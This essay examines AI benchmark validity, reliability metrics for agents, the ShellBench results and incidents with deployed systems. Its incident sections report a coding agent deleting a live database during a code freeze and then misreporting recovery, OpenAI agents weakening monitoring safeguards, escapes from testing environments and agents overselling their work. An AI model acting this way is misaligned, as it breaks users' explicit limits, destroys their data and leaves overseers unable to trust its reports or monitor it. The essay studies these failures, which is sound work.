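Even a test with correct answers, no leaks and small error bars can measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It poses school arithmetic word problems and checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the right number. A model could fail because it misreads the story in a problem or writes its answer in an unexpected format, though neither is a failure of mathematical reasoning.

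Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine how benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 linked scores to the abilities they were meant to measure. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many developers used whatever questions were readily available. Bean and colleagues cite the AIME mathematics exam, whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators. A high score therefore does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

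A benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability it is named for, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, so repeating the test does not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability, testing its parts separately, and measuring side requirements such as output format so that they do not distort the result. Their review ends in 2024, so it covers few of the agent benchmarks in use now, but the checklist results suggest that those are no better.

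### What flawed benchmarks still show, and how to repair them

A benchmark with many faults can still detect large differences between models. If 80 of 500 problems are impossible, a 10-point lead on the other 420 shrinks only to 8.4 points overall. SWE-bench Verified was informative in this way while scores were low. Faults distort comparisons most when scores are near the top of the scale or when the faults affect models unequally. For example, memorising some repairs raises a model's score, while a model that follows the airline's policy closely loses points when the answer key violates that policy.

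The 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro is also hard to attribute to faults alone, because strict tests and vague requests mostly lower scores. When OpenAI tested three models for memorised answers in early 2026, none could reproduce a complete repair from Pro, although later models may have seen more of it. The rise is good evidence that models became much better at such tasks, but a two-point lead on the same test doesn't reliably show that one model is better than another.

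Keeping a test private makes its answers less likely to enter the training data. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, as in GDPval, where experts in various occupations write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach is expensive, and it keeps outsiders from checking the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues could correct τ-bench only because its tasks were public.

Regularly replacing the questions limits how long a leak can matter, but makes scores from different editions hard to compare. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating tests from templates, so that an experimenter can rename fields, reorder a tool's responses or make tools fail at a chosen rate. An agent cannot look up the answers to these tasks because they do not exist until the test begins. However, generated variants can be harder than the originals, as they were in *GSM-Symbolic*, and one mistake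 in a template produces a wrong answer key for every task made from it.

None of these methods corrects a wrong answer key. That requires an audit, which now takes less work because models can read the tasks, run the tests and study failed attempts. But both the audit by Vendrow and colleagues and the audit of SWE-bench Verified started with questions that models had got wrong. They could find correct answers that the grader had rejected, but hardly any wrong answers that it had accepted, so their corrections mostly raise scores. OpenAI also looked for tests that were too lenient in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

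## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy, from February 2026

Even a benchmark with a correct answer key usually reports only the average share of tasks an agent completes. That average does not show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again, handle a reworded request, or identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University proposed measuring these qualities separately from accuracy, in work they revised that June.

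### Four dimensions from safety engineering

People who build aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars have long had to show regulators that their systems are dependable. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standards in these and other industries and found four recurring concerns:

- **Consistency:** flight-critical software must behave the same way every time.
- **Robustness:** aircraft sensors must keep working in extreme temperatures and under vibration.
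- **Predictability:** nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate how likely each one is.
- **Safety:** aviation standards allow at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but tolerate minor faults more often.

Rabanser and colleagues offer twelve measurements of agent reliability, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not try to estimate that probability for agents, because an agent can meet web pages and requests that nobody foresaw, and because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure. For example, they have not agreed on whether an agent fails if it gets the right result by breaking a rule.

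| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail |
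| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and function names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How far each stated confidence is from the actual outcome |
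| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How little harm the agent does when it breaks one |

### Calculating consistency and robustness

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

A benchmark's score is the average of its task scores. On a single task, an agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores only 0.04. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time also scores 0.64, because consistent failure counts the same as consistent success, which keeps the metric separate from accuracy.

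Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so a single failure lowers a task's consistency score from 1 to 0.36. Using so few runs also makes the least consistent agents seem more consistent than they are. Because five runs cannot split evenly, an agent with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

The two action metrics can differ widely. Suppose an agent searches, reads and writes on one run, and reads, searches and writes on the next. It uses the same mix of actions both times, so it scores 1 for action types. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so it scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order.

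Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users reword their requests scores 0.85, while an agent that solves 20% of tasks with either wording gets the maximum score of 1.

### Calibrated confidence that does not help

An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which tasks it got wrong. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. Agent A reports 70% confidence on every task. Agent B reports 95% on the tasks it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong.

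| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

To calculate calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. Agent A has no gap. Agent B is 5 points too cautious on 70 tasks and 30 points too confident on the other 30, so its average gap is 12.5 points.

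Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology*, published by the same Princeton group, counts ties as half, so Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Agent B's operator could catch all 30 failures by sending every task with a confidence below 50% to a person, while Agent A's operator would have to check every task or none.

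The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues use this score alone for the predictability dimension, but it partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports its average success rate, a, scores 1 − a(1 − a). That is 0.75 for an agent with 50% accuracy and 0.95 for one with 95%, although each agent states the same confidence for its successes as for its failures.

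### Rare but severe harm

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how much harm it does on those occasions:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, although most operators would consider the second agent more dangerous.

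Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging would hide rare disasters. The example shows that the safety score can hide them too, so an operator needs to see the number of severe violations as well as the score. Even that number can miss rare failures in a small test. An agent that does severe damage once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of showing no such failure in 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 tasks).

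### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 validation questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it.

For the robustness tests, GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user. One version of a GAIA question began "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In separate runs, software made tool calls fail with 20% probability, or changed data formats, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcript for broken rules.

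Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an overall reliability of 0.76, and another with 74.7% and 0.80. The less accurate agent has the higher outcome consistency, 0.72 compared with 0.64, probably because it fails many of the same questions every time. That consistency is no reason to choose it, so the reliability score is useful only alongside accuracy.

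Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Small models may also score well because there are more tasks they fail every time, and the formula counts repeated failure as consistent.

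Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but discrimination improved less. Discrimination stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' most confident answers were still no more accurate than a random selection of their answers. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Users could therefore estimate roughly how often these agents fail, but could not rely on confidence to identify which answers to check.

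Most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but rewording the request considerably lowered some models' accuracy, mainly on GAIA. A τ-bench request leads to a small set of valid function calls however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an agent that interprets a reworded question slightly differently can begin with a different web search, and later steps can move it further from the correct answer.

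The result for tool faults may be too favourable. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with successive chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment worked this way, only about 10% of the faults, or 2% of all calls, reached the agent. An agent making ten calls would then have had about a 19% chance of meeting any fault, compared with 89% if every injected fault had reached it.

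Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### A hundred everyday tasks

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks with one harness each are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) is a broader test of 100 everyday tasks, modelled on the kinds of request that recur among over 10 million real queries to AI assistants. A typical request has 43 words and comes with 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendars and outdated copies.

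A language model grades 90 of the tasks against a list of correctness and safety criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one. Programs grade the other ten.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that the first release covered 12 models in five harnesses and 53,100 attempts. A December revision increased this to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The figures below come from that revision. Agents attempted each task three times for every combination of model, harness and reasoning setting.

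| Model | Passed, one attempt | Passed, all three attempts | Correct attempts that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 37.0% | 17.0% | 22.9% |

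GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%, so it passed some attempts and failed others on 26.3%. Both figures come from the same sets of three attempts, although *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes them as a drop from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated. If the model had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all three attempts on only 24% of them.

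### The right restaurant without the right sources

In one ShellBench task, a user named Zainab wants a dinner recommendation for that evening. She asks for a short note that picks one restaurant, rules out the near misses and cites the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. The agent has 180 files to search.

Kesar Kitchen is the right choice. It has a confirmed table for four at 19:15, has noted the guests' shellfish and sesame allergies, and accepts a voucher that keeps the meal within the usual budget. Marlowe Bistro is closed for a private event, according to an email from that afternoon, though a saved web page shows it as open. Baan Thai's 19:15 table is at a different branch from the one nearby.

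The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because the note did not name all five required sources: the group chat, the travel entry in the calendar, the record of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

Whether this strictness is reasonable depends on the use. Zainab asked for the files, so the agents left part of her request undone, though she did not say there had to be five. Someone who only wants dinner would be happy with nearly all of the notes, but an accountant who has to justify a payment might find the same omission unacceptable.

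Strict grading also affects the measurement of consistency. An agent that recommends Kesar Kitchen three times but names all five files only twice counts as inconsistent, although its advice never changed. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so ShellBench's pass rates partly measure how completely agents document their work.

Rubio-Licht reports that omitted information caused 51% of the failures, and that the agents had already gathered that information in 87% of those cases. Koc and colleagues are more cautious about the dinner task in the December version. They note that the counts cannot show which files an agent read or why it left one out.

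### Safety failures in correct work

Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, and so would have passed a test of correctness alone, 4,560 (11.2%) failed a safety criterion. In November, EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reported a similar rate of 9.9% (2,589 of 26,151 such attempts).

The failures vary in seriousness. In a task about freight charges, 340 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that forbids recommending a duplicate payment or a wrong invoice total. Someone who followed such a recommendation could lose money. In another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the proposed plan did not properly cover picking up a child from school. An agent could fail that criterion just by not mentioning the pickup. ShellBench does not rate the severity of failures, so the 11.2% does not measure how often an agent would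 have caused real harm.

### Errors by the model judge

Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with them on 89.9% of 278 decisions. It was wrong more often when it marked a criterion as failed than when it marked one as passed. On safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of its 84 pass verdicts but only 10 of its 17 fail verdicts. Seventeen decisions are too few for a precise correction, but the true rate of safety failures could be well below 11.2%.

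Small errors by a judge add up when every criterion must pass. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets. A perfect answer to a task with eight criteria would then pass 85% of the time (0.98⁸), and three perfect answers would all pass only 62% of the time. Some of the variation that ShellBench attributes to agents therefore probably comes from the judge. The Princeton safety scores have a similar weakness because they depend on GPT-4o's reading of each transcript.

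### How much the harness matters

In ShellBench, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart when run in the same harness, while the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart for the same model. Among the five best models, however, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses, so when choosing among the leading models, the harness deserves about as much attention as the model.

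The harness can also affect consistency even when it hardly affects accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 54.6% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 54.1% in Claude Code, but it passed all three attempts in 41.7% of cases in Pi and 33.3% in Claude Code. This is one of the larger differences among many comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated it. The difference still supports the objection that the Princeton scores apply to a model in one harness and might differ in another.

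In both of those harnesses, about 13% of Gemini 4 Carbon's attempts failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. Their data cannot show whether the model, the harness or the computing service caused these failures.

### Whether better models would be reliable anyway

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models would not need it. A model that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence on every task. Smaller improvements help too. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 90% to 99%, its outcome consistency rises from 0.64 to 0.96.

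ShellBench gives this argument some support. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average score, also failed at least once on 35% of the tasks it passed at least once, compared with an average of 56% across all models and harnesses. It was therefore more consistent than most, unlike many of the larger models in the Princeton study.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which no model has reached on realistic tasks. Below that level, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon had almost the same pass rate, but Gemini failed a safety criterion more than three times as often in work that was otherwise correct. Even accuracy near 100% does not guarantee reliability. The best models on Humanity's First Exam did clearly worse when every repeat and variant had to be right.

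As agents improve, many companies will also give them harder work, on which they will again fail often enough to matter. A company that uses an agent only for tasks it nearly always completes may have little need for separate reliability scores.

### When variation is harmless

An agent that reaches the right result by a different route each time may be doing nothing wrong. A programmer can write the tests before or after the code, and an agent that knows several routes may cope better when one is blocked. In brainstorming, people ask again because they want different results. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out the action metrics where varied routes do no harm, but keeping them where auditors have to follow what an agent did.

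Harmless variation in actions explains little of the small gain in overall reliability. The two action metrics together make up a third of the consistency score and a ninth of the overall score, so if both fell from 1 to 0.5, the overall score would drop by only about 0.06. Outcome consistency, which ignores the actions taken, was also low.

### Setting a standard for use

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer can reject its mistakes. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds without supervision. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent work alone.

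Such a standard would also need a minimum accuracy. An agent that refused every refund would have perfect outcome consistency and would never overpay, but it would fail every customer who was owed money.

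## What happened in deployed systems, 2024 to 2026

Companies and governments deployed language models long before anyone had proposed minimum scores for consistency or safety, and some of the failures became public. A single incident shows how a system can fail and what the consequences are, but not how often such failures happen, since the news rarely covers conversations that go well. Trials and surveys from the same years give a better idea of how much of the models' work people can use.

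### Wrong advice from two chatbots

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page linked in that answer excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

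In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

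The chatbot's answer was a grounding failure because it contradicted Air Canada's own policy. The airline could have prevented it by checking the chatbot's answers against the policy page or having it quote that page. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the answer may have come from a script. The ruling is therefore better evidence about who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes than about how often language models make them.

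Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that the city's chatbot for small businesses misstated local policies and advised companies to break the law. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems, but the city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to "use its responses as legal or professional advice", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

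The chatbot had no dependable way to decline a question or pass it to someone who knew the law. The warning left business owners to check its answers, when they were asking because they did not know the rules. The city took almost two years to change course. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and said that ending it would help close a budget gap (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026)).

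### A database deleted during a code freeze

An agent with access to live systems can do damage directly. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from the company Replit and had ordered a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database anyway. The database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

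Lemkin also said the agent had fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible (SFist (2025)). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but said the company had backups and could restore a project with one click. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

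The agent broke an explicit instruction and then gave its user false information about how to repair the damage. Lemkin's freeze was only text in the agent's input, and no technical limit stopped the agent from deleting live data. If Replit's software had given the agent a copy of the database to work on, or had required Lemkin's approval for each deletion, the same mistake would have done little harm. The agent later said it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause, since models' accounts of their own behaviour often don't reflect its real causes.

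### Failures in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)). This is a safety failure in the sense of the previous section, because the changes made later failures harder to notice. A company can prevent this by keeping its monitoring software where the monitored agents cannot change it.

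In another case that month, a reasoning error led OpenAI to withdraw three proofs from its collection of mathematical results. One argument contained a sign error, and other work depended on that argument (The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)). A complete formal proof would have exposed the error before publication.

In 2026, models from several developers entered real outside systems during misconfigured tests. That November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged escapes from testing environments.

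### Developers with and without AI tools

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to find out whether AI tools saved experienced programmers time. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took longer with AI than without it.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these changes in working time:

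| Developers | Effect of allowing AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

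Suppose AI makes no difference to half of a developer's tasks and cuts the other half from ten hours to two. If she submits only the first half, the trial will find no benefit, although AI saves her eight hours on the second. METR therefore thinks its later figures probably understate the savings. Its February 2026 progress report concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, though the trial cannot measure by how much.

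Developers' own estimates are higher. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew that earlier studies had found people overestimating such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also put the gain in March 2025 at a factor of 1.3, although the trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value differs from speed, but the contrast is a reason to discount the larger figures.

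### Code that passes its tests

A repair succeeds on SWE-bench if it passes the project's tests, but in real projects a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) must also agree to merge it into the main version. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

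Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these. METR then divided the models' approval rates by that figure:

adjusted approval rate = approval rate for the model / approval rate for people

A model with a raw rate of 34% would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%. The maintainers' adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

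Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as poor style. Earlier audits of SWE-bench had mostly found the opposite problem, with tests rejecting good fixes. Correcting those tests alone would not make the score a reliable measure of usable code.

The comparison disadvantages the models because each had a single attempt, whereas a programmer can revise her work after a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems. However, METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of rejected changes may be lower now.

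### How companies limit their agents

Teams that run agents for real users have dealt with unreliability mainly by restricting what the agents do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 such teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in. Fewer errors can accumulate in such short runs, and the person can correct one before the agent builds on it.

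The teams also depend on people to judge quality, and human evaluation is the main method for 74% of the systems. Most teams use no formal benchmark, partly because none fits their work. About half of the users are the company's own employees. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that they released agents internally first, where mistakes would do less harm and coworkers could watch the results.

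Switching to a newer model with better test scores does not always improve a deployed system. Some teams keep an old model running because their prompts and checks depend on how it behaves, and replacing it can break a working system.

Despite these limits, the teams reported large savings. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval so clinicians don't have to, and another helps engineers sort through software incidents. Interviewees said that even agents that take minutes to respond finish such work about ten times faster than people.

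These reports come from the people who built the agents, many of whom Pan and colleagues reached through their own professional networks. The main figures also leave out projects that never reached a pilot, which makes agents look more successful than they are across all attempts to use them. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025, so companies may now allow agents more steps.

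### Agents' Last Exam

Some researchers think benchmarks predict usefulness poorly because their tasks are too short and too unlike paid work. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built a test from projects that professionals had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. More than 250 experts helped create it, and its 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields of work. Only about 10% of the tasks are public, to limit contamination.

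The agent works on a virtual computer with the software that people in the field would use. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame and matching the colours. Applying a single colour filter would be too small a task. "Design an RPG game with monsters" is unsuitable because it has no defined correct result. Rebuilding a particular existing game is acceptable because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

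The strongest combination of model and harness in the study was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. It scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, but less than 50% on the exam's easiest tier and less than 10% on its hardest. On average, the common combinations fully completed less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do much better. A full pass is also a strict standard for a project that would take a person weeks, since a nearly finished video may still save an editor most of the work. Sun and colleagues regard the gap between test scores and economic benefit as largely an evaluation problem. But a more realistic test does not make an agent's work easier to check, and it still leaves out tasks whose results nobody can specify in advance.

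### OpenAI's research tasks

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks from its researchers' daily work without human help. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success rate depended heavily on the task. EconoTimes reports that they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The average is therefore a poor guide to how far researchers can trust agents with either task.

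OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. In a made-up example, agents succeed at 25% of model-serving tasks and 79% of monitoring tasks. If researchers first delegate only model-serving code and later make monitoring 40% of what they delegate, the average success rate rises from 25% to 47% although the agents are no better at either job. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide a real improvement. The figures show that agents were finishing more of the work people gave them, but not how much of the rise came from better models.

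### Why scores and use diverge

A benchmark fixes the request, the data and the standard of success in advance, but at work a manager may ask for "the usual report" and expect the agent to know which customers to leave out. Even ShellBench, which draws on real personal requests, has to turn each one into a fixed list of criteria. OpenAI found a similar difficulty with coding tests made from public projects. The original programmers often settled the details in long discussions, so the written problem description may not match the code they accepted or its tests.

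Many standards are unwritten. An experienced programmer knows her project's conventions for naming functions and which parts of the code to leave alone. An agent that has seen only the bug report may write a change that passes every test but that a maintainer still rejects.

Live data also changes while an agent works. In a company, a colleague may edit a file after the agent has read it, or a new refund policy may replace the one in the agent's instructions. An agent's own mistakes can persist too, as Lemkin's deleted database showed. In Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, every attempt starts from the same prepared state, so a bad attempt doesn't affect the next.

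Average scores also don't measure how much each failure costs. Suppose an agent saves its owner $10 on each task but destroys $20,000 worth of data once in every 1,000 tasks. It is right 99.9% of the time, but its owner loses about $10 per task on average.

A benchmark's grader usually costs little to run, while a company that deploys an agent has to pay someone to check its work or accept the risk of not checking. Checking is harder when the agent exaggerates what it has done, because the reviewer can't rely on its report to find the weak parts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy and oversold work, mainly from Anthropic's models. It acknowledges that these problems are more common in its examples than in ordinary use, because the tasks were often very difficult and their results hard to check.

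### When checking costs more than the work saved

Suppose a programmer could repair a fault herself in D minutes. Describing it to an agent takes r minutes, reviewing the agent's change takes c minutes, and the change is right with probability p. If it is wrong, she discards it and does the work herself. Her expected time is then

r + c + (1 − p) × D

The agent saves her time only if r + c is less than p × D. In the table, she would need 60 minutes on her own and spends five minutes on the request.

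| Agent's change | Success rate | Review | Expected rework | Total | Compared with 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with good tests | 80% | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | Saves 33 minutes |
| Large and unfamiliar | 80% | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 67 minutes | Loses 7 minutes |
| Large and unfamiliar | 95% | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 58 minutes | Saves 2 minutes |

In the second row, the agent is right four times out of five, but she still loses time by using it. Raising its success rate to 95% saves nine minutes per repair, while making the change easier to review saves 40 minutes. This helps explain why teams value small changes, good tests and clear records of what an agent did, even though none of these raises its accuracy score.

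Skipping the review becomes more tempting as the agent improves. At a 99% success rate, she would spend about 83 hours on reviews for every error she caught. That time is well spent if a missed error could corrupt every customer's records, but not if it would only misplace a button. The calculation assumes that she catches every error and always repairs it correctly. Neither is certain, and a tired reviewer may approve a plausible mistake.

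### Benefits where people review the work

The gains can be very large where people can review the results efficiently. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days when someone contributed, the merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These figures are rough because three AI models estimated the times, and some code merged on one day may have been written earlier.

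Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude led a task if it completed most of the work from a broad request under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

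Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. In a company survey of 101 people, the typical respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the leading agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that the agents were valuable even though they finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. OpenAI researchers still complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgment about what to study.
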